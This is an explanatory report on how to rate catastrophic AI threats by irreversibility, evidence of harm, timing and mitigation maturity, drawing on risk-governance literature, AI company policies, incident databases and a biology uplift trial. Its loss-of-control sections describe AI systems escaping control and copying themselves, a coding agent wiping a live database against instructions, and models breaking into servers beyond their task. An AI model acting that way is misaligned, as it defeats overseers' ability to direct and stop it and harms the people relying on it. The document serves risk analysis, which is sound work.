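# Rating catastrophic AI threats by irreversibility, evidence of harm, timeline and mitigation maturity

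## What a threat rating is and where the four dimensions come from

A threat rating scheme is a method for comparing the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to large-scale harm. Each threat is one specific route to harm, such as a small group using a chatbot's help to make a pathogen, or an AI system escaping its developer's control and copying itself elsewhere. Raters ask the same questions about every threat and record each answer as a level on a scale. AI companies use these schemes to decide which dangers to test their models for, and researchers use them to decide which dangers deserve money and attention first.

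Besides the size of the harm, which risk analysts call severity, four questions recur. Irreversibility is about whether anyone can stop, repair or compensate for the harm once it has happened. Evidence of harm is about whether anyone has observed the harm or only argued that it could happen. Imminence is about how soon it could come, and mitigation maturity is about whether tested defences exist or only ideas for them.

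### The parts of a scheme

A rating scheme has five parts: a list of threats, a set of dimensions, a written description of each level (an anchor), a rater, and a rule for using the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has all five. Its list had 24 AI risks, and its dimensions included severity, the vulnerability of different groups and the responsibility of different actors. Severity ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the anchor for the "substantial" level was 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. The raters were 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds whose participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The rule was to rank the risks so that decision-makers know where to spend limited resources.

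A scale like this is ordinal, meaning that its levels are ordered but the distances between them are undefined. The level above "substantial" is "severe", which extends to a million deaths, so a disaster that kills 200 people gets the same rating as one that kills 900,000.

Small choices about the list of risks and the rubric's anchors can change the results. Saeri and colleagues list "dangerous capabilities" separately from "weapons and cyberattacks", though they acknowledge that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Both ranked among the five most severe risks, so merging them would move another risk into the top five. The rubric's anchors described ten areas of harm, none of which covered AI systems themselves, so experts rating the risk to AI welfare were told to adapt the column on human rights. Several commented that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing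 more than a view of the risk.

### Screening, ranking and triggering

People use threat ratings for three purposes. One is screening, where an organisation decides whether to take up a threat at all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous model capabilities, the company monitors most closely the capabilities that meet five pass-or-fail criteria. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are instead on a list for further research. This doesn't mean that OpenAI considers nuclear weapons a mild threat, because failing a screen is different from getting a low rating.

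Ranking puts the threats in order. The argument for it is that organisations have finite resources and have to triage, which Saeri and colleagues note is the starting point of the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

A trigger ties a level to an action. OpenAI defines a High and a Critical threshold for each capability it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This if-then structure suits dangers that nobody has seen yet, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of such policies by an industry body of leading AI developers. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work after assessing how capable its Astra model might be at cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI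 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company had concluded that Astra might have reached Critical and was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the 2025 thresholds may change.

A rating has to meet different requirements for each of the three jobs. If every rater scores every threat too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a trigger fires too early and a screen lets in threats it should have kept out. So a scheme that works well for setting research priorities may be a poor guide to when a company should stop training a model.

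### Risk, hazard and the risk matrix

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a volcano or a model that can write working malware. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The international standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In its summary of the standard, SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, notes that people often express risk as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood. Likelihood here means the chance that the event happens within a stated period.

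A risk matrix does the combining with a table. The US Department of Defense wrote one into a system-safety standard in 1984, and engineers, drug makers and cybersecurity teams now use their own versions. A small one might look like this:

| Likelihood per year | Minor (injuries only) | Serious (1 to 1,000 deaths) | Catastrophic (over 1,000 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (over 10%) | Medium | High | High |
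| Possible (1% to 10%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 1%) | Low | Low | Medium |

A dam whose failure would kill 5,000 people, with a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, belongs in the bottom right cell and gets a "medium". A factory accident that would kill 20 people, with a 5% chance per year, belongs in the middle cell and also gets a "medium". Multiplying severity by likelihood gives 5 expected deaths a year for the dam and 1 for the factory. The matrix loses some information and has other mathematical faults, but people without exact figures can use it to sort a long list quickly.

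With AI threats, both axes cause trouble.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

The threshold for the worst level differs greatly between documents. OpenAI alone has two, one in its 2025 policy and a far lower one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), defines catastrophe by the share of humanity affected. For comparison, the Frontier Model Forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, which covers emergencies of all kinds.

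| Source | Term | Human harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, 2025 preparedness policy | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
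| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic | About 10% of the world's population affected | No figure |

The table doesn't run neatly from lenient to strict, because neither OpenAI's 2025 policy nor the Delphi study has the higher threshold for every kind of harm. An attack that killed 5,000 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy but would rank one level below catastrophic in the Delphi study. A financial collapse that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic in the Delphi study but would probably fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions".

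Each pair of death and dollar figures implies an exchange rate between lives and money. OpenAI's governance framework treats 50 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million per death. The rate is very roughly $100 million per death in OpenAI's 2025 policy and $100,000 in the Delphi study. The last two rates differ by a factor of about a thousand, though people might well cite the two schemes side by side, and presumably nobody chose that difference on purpose.

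The same headline figure can therefore describe very different harms. A loss of $100 billion, which one very destructive hurricane can cause, gets a 5, and so do a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the anchors at one level may not be equivalent, since "authoritarian lock-in" might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The bands described in the paper's text also leave a gap between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which begins above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

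Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm from which humanity can eventually recover, and call unrecoverable harm existential risk. Their severity scale therefore already includes irreversibility, and a rater who also scored it separately would count it twice.

### Likelihood without precedent

People estimate the likelihood of familiar hazards by counting past failures. Nuclear engineers, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, can base their estimates on how often pumps and valves have failed. But estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist tend to come from expert opinion.

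A record of no events is weak evidence about how likely a threat is. Suppose a certain kind of AI-assisted attack has been possible for three years and hasn't happened. If its chance in any one year is *p*, the chance of three years without an attack is (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% for every *p* up to about 63%. By the usual statistical standard, then, three years without an attack can't rule out an annual chance of one in two, let alone distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand. Thirty such years would lower the upper limit from 63% to about 10%, but only if the annual chance had stayed constant, and it won't have, because AI systems change every few months.

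This uncertainty carries over to any product of severity and likelihood. A threat that would kill a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year if its annual chance is 0.1%, and to 100,000 if the chance is 10%. Reasonable people could hold either estimate, and using the matrix above they would rate the threat "medium" at 0.1% and "high" at 10%. A panel of experts can supply a likelihood estimate, but Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

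Likelihood is still necessary, because anyone choosing between two precautions relies on some probability, even if they never write it down. But some other properties of a threat are easier to judge. A biologist who doesn't know the odds of a pathogen's release can still say whether anyone could recall it afterward. This is the main argument for adding dimensions, and risk researchers were making it well before anyone applied it to AI.

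### Klinke and Renn's eight criteria

The lineage goes back to the German Advisory Council on Global Change, known by its German initials WBGU. In a 1998 report on global environmental risks, WBGU's *World in Transition*, the Council proposed to sort risks into classes and then assign a management strategy to each class. Ortwin Renn, a member of the Council, and Andreas Klinke, who worked with him on the classification, set out the reasoning at length in a working paper, and a journal article followed in 2002. Where the available knowledge is good, Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, are content with probability times damage. Where the knowledge is poor and the possible damage very large, they think that weighing risks against benefits is inadequate, because nobody can exclude a nasty surprise, and that some aversion to risk is appropriate. They use eight criteria:

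- extent of damage
- probability of occurrence
- incertitude, or how much remains unknown after the experts have estimated the first two
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, or how long it lasts
- reversibility, or whether people can restore the situation that existed before
- delay effect, or the time between the initial event and the damage
- potential of mobilization, or how much social conflict and protest the risk provokes

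Eight criteria would give 256 combinations even with two levels each. Klinke and Renn reduced these to six classes according to which criteria reach an extreme, and named the classes after figures in Greek myth.

The Sword of Damocles class holds risks with a very low probability and very high damage, such as nuclear power stations and large dams. Experts know both quantities reasonably well, so ordinary risk analysis still works. Pandora's box holds risks whose damage is widespread, long-lasting and irreversible, while its probability and extent remain largely guesswork. Persistent organic pollutants are the standard example: once they are in the environment, nobody can collect them again. Cassandra holds risks that are both probable and very damaging but slow to arrive, such as climate change. Here the danger lies partly in the delay itself, because the belief that someone will find a remedy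 in time becomes an excuse to do nothing. (The other three are Cyclops, where experts can estimate the maximum damage but not the probability; Pythia, where they can estimate neither; and Medusa, where the public is far more worried than the experts are.)

The class of a risk determines the response. Klinke and Renn recommend strategies based on scientific assessment for Damocles and Cyclops, precaution for Pythia and Pandora's box, and public discussion for Cassandra and Medusa. Two risks with the same expected damage can thus call for quite different policies, which a single cell in a matrix cannot show. Their later article, *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, extends the approach to risks whose effects spread far beyond where they start.

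### Where each of the four dimensions comes from

The four dimensions have different origins, and some have more precedent than others. Neither ISO 31000 nor any of the other schemes described above uses exactly these four, and the set is not an established standard.

Of the four dimensions, irreversibility has the clearest origin in earlier work. It is one of Klinke and Renn's eight criteria, and it also appears in OpenAI's screen and in the Frontier Model Forum's list of features that distinguish extreme AI risks. The Forum, however, combines it with speed, so a risk qualifies if its impact could be instantaneous *or* irreversible. A sudden power cut that engineers repair within a day would count as instantaneous but not irreversible.

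The concepts closest to evidence of harm are incertitude, from the environmental literature, and what the Frontier Model Forum calls credibility, meaning there is a credible pathway to extreme harm. Credibility is a lower standard than evidence of harm, because a pathway can be credible even if nobody has ever observed the harm. The Forum concedes that developers currently work from limited evidence.

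Imminence and Klinke and Renn's delay effect measure different intervals. Delay is the time between the trigger and the damage, while imminence is the time from today until the threat could materialise. Greenhouse gases have a long delay even though the trigger occurred long ago. An AI-assisted cyberattack might be years away but do its damage within hours. Saeri and colleagues don't rate timing. They ask every expert about the same five years, from late 2025 to late 2030, so a threat that is near certain in 2035 would get a low rating.

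Mitigation maturity is the dimension furthest from the older literature, which classifies risks first and then uses the classification to choose defences. The Delphi study comes closest to it by having experts rate each risk under two scenarios, one in which organisations add no further AI-specific defences and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 in the first scenario to 5 in the second. This resembles the distinction between inherent risk, before defences are counted, and residual risk, which remains after them, although the first scenario includes whatever organisations already do. The comparison measures how much experts expect defences to help, not whether anyone has built and tested them.

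## Irreversibility: whether the harm can be undone

Risk researchers have rated irreversibility since the 1990s, but people use the word for at least four different situations.

- Nobody can stop the process. Once the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) are on thousands of private computers, the developer can't call them back.
- Nobody can repair the damage. If a poison attack kills 300 people, they stay dead even if the police seize the rest of the poison the same afternoon.
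- Nobody can compensate the victims. An insurer can make good a stolen pension in full, but no sum of money makes up for a lost child.
- Future choices are closed for good. Extinction does this, and so would a government that used AI surveillance to make its own removal impossible.

A threat can be irreversible in one of these ways and reversible in another. The leaked weights cannot be recalled, but they may not have hurt anyone yet. The deaths from the poison attack cannot be undone, but the attack is over in a day and the country can still govern itself. If raters are asked only whether the harm is reversible, one may think of the dead and another of the country, and they will give different answers even if they agree on the facts.

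### How existing schemes define it

Human rights work has a well-established version of this idea in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies judge the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and "irremediable character". The UN's official companion guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains that an impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return the victims to a situation as good as the one they were in before. Money counts as a remedy only if it can do this. The definition combines repair and compensation, and leaves out whether anyone can stop the harmful process.

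An impact can be severe on any one of the three grounds, although the guide notes that graver and wider impacts are often harder to remedy. It also notes that remediability can change with time. A company can reinstate an unfairly dismissed worker the next week, but after a long delay the worker may have moved away to find other work. Companies that can't address every impact at once should therefore start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable. A low probability alone doesn't justify delaying work on a severe impact.

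The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing what AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has the same three components of severity. It uses the term reversibility, and raters consider how much effort it would take to undo the harm and for whom. Suppose an automated benefits system wrongly stops paying 1,000 people for three months. Back pay would fully compensate those who could live on savings, but not those who were evicted in the meantime. The method has no fixed levels, so each team decides whether to use numbers, words or a matrix. It also places the time frame of an impact under scope, so a careless team could count a long-lasting harm twice, under both scope and reversibility.

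Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, grades loss of control by severity and "persistence" (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Loss of control means situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting the damaging process it has already begun. Apollo compares this to stopping a row of dominoes partway, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. The poison attack would be irremediable under the UN test but low on persistence.

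One taxonomy divides loss of control into three degrees. Deviation is fairly easy for people to contain. Bounded Loss of Control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict Loss of Control is permanent and as severe as possible, as extinction would be. Deviation covers losses up to about $1.4 billion, a threshold taken from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

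To place real scenarios on this scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost to score both severity and persistence, because the scenarios contained little detail about persistence and longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more. The least expensive scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71 out of 100 on each axis, and the most expensive, at $550 trillion, scores 100 on each. None of the twelve is cheap enough to count as a Deviation. Because each scenario gets the same score on both axes, persistence adds no information to severity. Stix and colleagues consider the two nearly equivalent for these scenarios. That may be right, but the method would also give the same score to a $30 billion blackout that engineers end in a week and a $30 billion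 contamination that lasts for decades.

A threat's definition can also include irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare two official definitions of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by an international group of experts, applies the term only where there is "no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies it whenever people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A coding agent that wiped a company's live database against explicit instructions would arguably qualify under the code but not under the report. A rater who starts from the report's definition has therefore already settled most of the irreversibility rating.

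*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies seven dimensions to six catastrophic risks. Reversibility is not one of the seven, although the paper cites two earlier lists that contain it or something close to it.

The schemes also differ on whose situation has to be restored for a harm to count as reversible. The UN and the Council of Europe apply the test to individual people. Grey and Segerie apply it to humanity as a whole, so they list the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, among the disasters that allow recovery. Both views are reasonable, but the individual version is of little use for comparing catastrophes, because every threat that kills people would get the highest rating.

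### An illustrative five-level scale

The illustrative scale below combines the four meanings and rates harm to a society as a whole. No organisation uses it. Raters choose the highest level whose anchor fits.

| Level | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can stop the process and restore what was lost within weeks | An AI agent deletes a company's records, and engineers recover them from a backup |
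| 2 | People can stop the process, and can repair the damage or fully compensate the victims, but only over years or at great expense | A cyberattack destroys a region's transformers without causing deaths, and replacing them takes two years |
| 3 | People can stop the process, but some of the damage is beyond repair and compensation | A chemical attack planned with AI help kills 2,000 people |
| 4 | Nobody can stop the process with existing means, but people can still adapt and look for new ones | An engineered virus spreads worldwide and keeps circulating |
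| 5 | People have permanently lost the ability to choose another course | Humanity dies out, or a regime becomes impossible to remove |

The order of the levels is a judgement. A self-copying program that only sends junk mail, but does so forever, would get a 4, one level above the attack that kills 2,000 people. This makes sense because severity has its own column, where the junk mail would be at the bottom. The four meanings don't match closely enough for one number to represent them all, so a careful rater would also record a yes or no for each, because an emergency planner can learn more from "can't be stopped, can be repaired" than from "4".

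This scale partly overlaps with mitigation maturity. The virus is at level 4 only because nobody can stop it with existing means, and a good vaccine could move it to level 3. If the lack of a vaccine also lowers the mitigation rating, the same gap counts twice. To avoid this, raters could count defences that prevent the harm, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, under mitigation, and those that limit or repair it afterward under irreversibility.

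### Why irreversibility matters beyond severity

A separate rating for irreversibility might seem redundant if the rater has already estimated the full size of the harm, including how long it would last.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that someone could develop now or later, before anyone knew how much people would come to value it as wilderness. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it if the wilderness turns out to matter little, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. Preservation therefore has an extra value, on top of its expected benefits, because it lets people use information that arrives later. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

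The same reasoning applies to a company deciding when to release an AI system. Suppose release brings a benefit of 10 now and 20 later, but there is a 20% chance that the system is unsafe and causes a harm of 100. If the company waits, it gives up the 10 but learns whether the system is safe before deciding.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, harm irreversible | 10 + 20 − 0.2 × 100 | 10 |
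| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0.8 × 20 | 16 |
| Deploy now, withdraw the system if unsafe | 10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 | 22 |

Waiting is worth 16, compared with 10 for deploying now. All 16 comes from what the company learns, because if it waited, learned nothing and then deployed, it would expect 20 − 20 = 0. A company that ignored the chance to learn would deploy now, because it would compare the 10 only with the zero from never deploying.

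In the third row, the company can withdraw the system after it has done a harm of 20, though it then loses the later benefit too. Deploying at once is now the best choice. The chance that the system is unsafe hasn't changed, nor has the harm of 100 that an unsafe system would do if left running. The only difference is that the company can stop it, which raises the value of deploying from 10 to 22. Ratings of severity and likelihood alone would not reflect that difference.

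Reversibility also changes how much risk is worth taking. When the harm is irreversible, deploying is better than waiting only if the chance of an unsafe system is below 12.5%. When the company can withdraw the system, deploying is better at any chance below 50%. Estimates of likelihood for AI threats are poor, but experts who can't tell whether the chance is 15% or 40% could still agree that the company should wait if the harm is irreversible and deploy if it can withdraw the system.

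The argument depends on what people learn by waiting. If the company's tests miss half of all unsafe systems, waiting is worth only 8, and deploying at once is better again even though the harm is irreversible. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the argument also depends on Arrow and Fisher's assumption that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If deployment is the only way to learn, waiting is worth nothing, and the assumption is doubtful for AI because developers discover many faults only when people start using a system.

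The usual compromise is a staged release. Suppose the company first deploys at a tenth of the full scale, which brings a tenth of the immediate benefit and a tenth of the harm, and expands only if all goes well. This trial is worth 1 + 16 − 2 = 15, nearly as much as waiting for perfect information. But if the harm spreads by itself, a small release can do as much damage as a large one. The expected harm is then the full 20 instead of 2, and the trial is worth 1 at most. Staged release is therefore a poor safeguard against an AI system that might copy itself across the internet, though it works well for harms that people can contain.

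### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the logic of option value but thinks the word "irreversible" is badly defined. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in only one direction. An afternoon without electricity can't be recovered, and neither can an extinct species. This matters for policy because many rules treat irreversibility as sufficient on its own. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Sunstein (2002) quotes it in *The Paralyzing Principle* as an example of a sensible, weak form of precaution. But if every loss is irreversible, the word "serious" no longer limits which threats are covered. The UN's test for companies is open to the same complaint, since a small but irremediable impact could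 count as severe.

Sunstein responds by replacing the loose idea with one of two narrower ones. The first is option value. The second is that some losses are distinctive in kind, so nothing else makes up for them, as many people feel about the extinction of a species.

Option value is a better basis than distinctiveness for rating catastrophic threats, because a rater can check whether people who later regretted the outcome could still do anything about it. The lost afternoon gets a low rating because hardly any later decision depends on it. Distinctiveness is closer to a claim about how bad a loss is, which belongs under severity, but it still has some relevance here. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that a loss can be irreparable because the available remedy isn't enough, and that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. A panel of engineers and economists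 may therefore be badly placed to judge whether compensation has made the victims whole.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, where money spent on equipment that has only one use is hard to recover, so a policy's costs can be permanent as well as its benefits. Delaying an AI system that would have found a new treatment means some patients die who would have lived, and ending the delay doesn't bring them back. A country that pauses might also permanently lose a technical lead.

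The worked example already accounts for this by subtracting the immediate benefit of 10, which waiting sacrifices forever. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is the better choice only if the immediate benefit is below 16. If it were 17, because the system would save lives this year, the company should deploy even though the possible harm is irreversible. Sunstein describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to keep one's options open while new information comes in, and that premium can be too high. So raters should apply the irreversibility scale to the proposed precaution as well as to the threat. A six-month pause that a company can end on any day would usually rate lower than a release of model weights, but not every precaution will.

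### Slow harms without a point of no return

Unlike most of the threats above, gradual loss of human influence has no recognisable moment when the harm happens. In Grey and Segerie's account of such systemic risks, people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, power becomes concentrated in fewer hands, and today's values become fixed before anyone has had time to improve them. This can happen without any individual AI system misbehaving. Chin lists gradual and sudden loss of control separately. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, so their graph omits one of the threats for which persistence matters most.

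Raters underrate the irreversibility of these threats when they rate each year's change separately. In a hypothetical tax office, 1,000 staff can do the work without AI. Each year 10% of those remaining leave, and the office gives their work to an AI system instead of hiring replacements. If running the office without AI and training newcomers takes 500 experienced people, the office can go back to its old way of working at any point in the first six years. In the seventh year the number falls from 531 to 478, and it no longer can. Someone rating each year separately would have given the first six years a 1 or a 2, because the office could have reversed any one year's loss by hiring. They would have wrongly given the seventh year the same rating, because the office lost only 53 people that year, fewer than in any earlier year.

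Raters should therefore score the completed process instead of the next step, as they already do for other threats. They rate a pandemic, for example, by its full course rather than its first infection. On the illustrative scale, gradual loss of human influence would be a 5 if it ran its course, because the people who might want to reverse it would no longer have the skills or the authority. The present situation is perhaps a 2. It is better to record both scores, with a rough estimate of when reversal would become impossible, than to record either alone. If a scheme has room for only one, it should be the 5, so that the rating is comparable with those of other threats.

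The irreversibility rating describes how reversible an outcome would be if it happened. Doubts about whether a trend will continue that far belong under likelihood and evidence of harm. Separating the two partly addresses the concern that this approach rewards speculation. Almost any trend ends in disaster if extended far enough, so a rater could give a 5 even to smartphones.

But a claim of permanence needs support, because people have often been wrong about it. East Germany's government looked secure in early 1989 and had lost power by the following spring. A rater who gives a 5 to an AI-backed dictatorship should be able to name something that would keep it from falling the same way. For example, past regimes fell when soldiers and officials stopped obeying orders, but a regime that ran on AI systems might not need their obedience. If the rater can't name such a barrier, a 4 is easier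 to justify.

The two numbers also help in deciding when to act. Under the UN's rule, companies give priority to impacts that delay would make impossible to remedy, even if they are still easy to remedy today. A threat rated "2 now, 5 later" fits that description. In the tax office, hiring 100 people after the first year would have fully restored the old capacity, but after the seventh, too few experienced staff would have been left to train anyone new.

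## Evidence of harm: documented cases and theoretical arguments

An AI-backed dictatorship may deserve the highest rating for irreversibility even though nobody has ever seen one. Raters record this lack of observed cases under evidence of harm.

### Hazards and incidents

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates harm that has happened from harm that could happen. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident is serious if, for example, someone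 dies, and it is a disaster if it disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The definitions are good for sorting news reports but too coarse for comparing threats. Near misses count as hazards, and so do risks that nobody has yet seen any sign of, provided they could lead to harm. A self-driving car that stops a metre short of a child is therefore in the same category as a danger described only in a paper. Training a model on proprietary material can count as an incident because it may infringe copyright, even though many hazards are far more worrying.

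Under the OECD's definition, disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a two-week blackout that engineers fully repaired might not qualify unless it also killed someone. A rater who used the OECD's labels as evidence levels would therefore partly count irreversibility twice.

### An evidence ladder

The illustrative ladder below has six rungs. Raters place a threat on the highest rung that its evidence reaches.

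| Rung | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument only | A regime uses AI to make its own removal impossible |
| 2 | Capability shown in a test | AI models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory biology |
| 3 | Harmful behaviour shown in a controlled setting | Chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, during safety tests |
| 4 | Real incident with little damage | AI agents break into a company's systems and take a limited amount of private data |
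| 5 | Documented serious harm | A self-driving test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 |
| 6 | Repeated harm that is serious in total | People use an AI image generator to make thousands of sexual deepfakes an hour |

Rung 2 covers capabilities, such as being able to explain how to break into a server, while rung 3 covers harmful behaviour, such as a model breaking into a server when its task doesn't call for it. For threats that involve human attackers, the equivalent of rung 3 is an experiment in which people do a dangerous task, or a safe imitation of it, better with AI than without.

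Rung 6 covers harms that may look minor individually, so a rater who looked only for one big event would miss them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents, including the chatbot Grok's production of non-consensual images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but they rated the millions of images together at 4 or 5.

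AI's role is fairly clear in the examples for rungs 5 and 6, but many other cases are less clear. Several families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can determine whether psychological harm linked to an individual conversation would have happened without the AI. A rater therefore has to decide whether an allegation is enough for rung 5, and should record that decision, since another rater may reasonably wait for a court to rule.

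A threat's rung also depends on the size of the harm. Deepfake fraud is on rung 6, and such scams remain prominent among the cases in the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue. A deepfake that starts a war is on rung 1. If a rater files both under "deepfakes", evidence of fraud gets counted as evidence that a deepfake could start a war. Human extinction can't reach the upper rungs, because nobody would survive to record it. Evidence about threats this severe has to come from arguments, tests and smaller events.

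### What incident databases can and cannot show

Incident databases are the obvious place to look for evidence on rungs 4 to 6. One is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which listed about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

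One well-documented entry can move a threat up the ladder, because it proves that a certain kind of harm can happen. Entries also describe how the harm happened, which helps engineers prevent the next case. But even large numbers of entries are weak evidence of how common the harm is. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how often people report a harm, how much they use the AI systems, and how often each use does harm.

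One analysis examined conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor contained 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The analysis then used OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data to estimate how often chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

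| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly ten times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by about two thirds |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | Three times as many |
| Share of those conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

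The problem grew tenfold, grew by two thirds or shrank by almost half, depending on the row. The estimates are rough, since they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and most of the harmful conversations presumably didn't end in injury. Even so, the true number of cases is far higher than the handful of individual cases in the database.

The gaps are also systematic. *Whose Risks Count?*, a 2026 study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that they favour novel and emotive stories, and that a report can take months to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out that slow-building harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that a journalist could report. Editors' choices also affect which cases are recorded.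 One 2026 roundup from the AI Incident Database contained a cluster of cases from Kosovo because an editor chose to search the local press there, and the editor warned readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of frequency.

Failed attempts are the biggest gap in the evidence on catastrophic threats. Every incident database would record a disaster that killed thousands, but attackers don't announce their plans and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, failed attacks go unreported. When the researchers tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they had to label both trends "unclassifiable".

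### Biological misuse: a trial with an unclear result

One of the most discussed catastrophic threats is that people without laboratory training could use AI to make a dangerous pathogen. AI models do very well on written biology tests, which puts the threat on rung 2. However, someone who knows the right answers may still lack the practical skill to keep cell cultures alive.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them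 the techniques. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that would normally block some answers.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show an effect of AI, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be between about 1.6% and about 17%.

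The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

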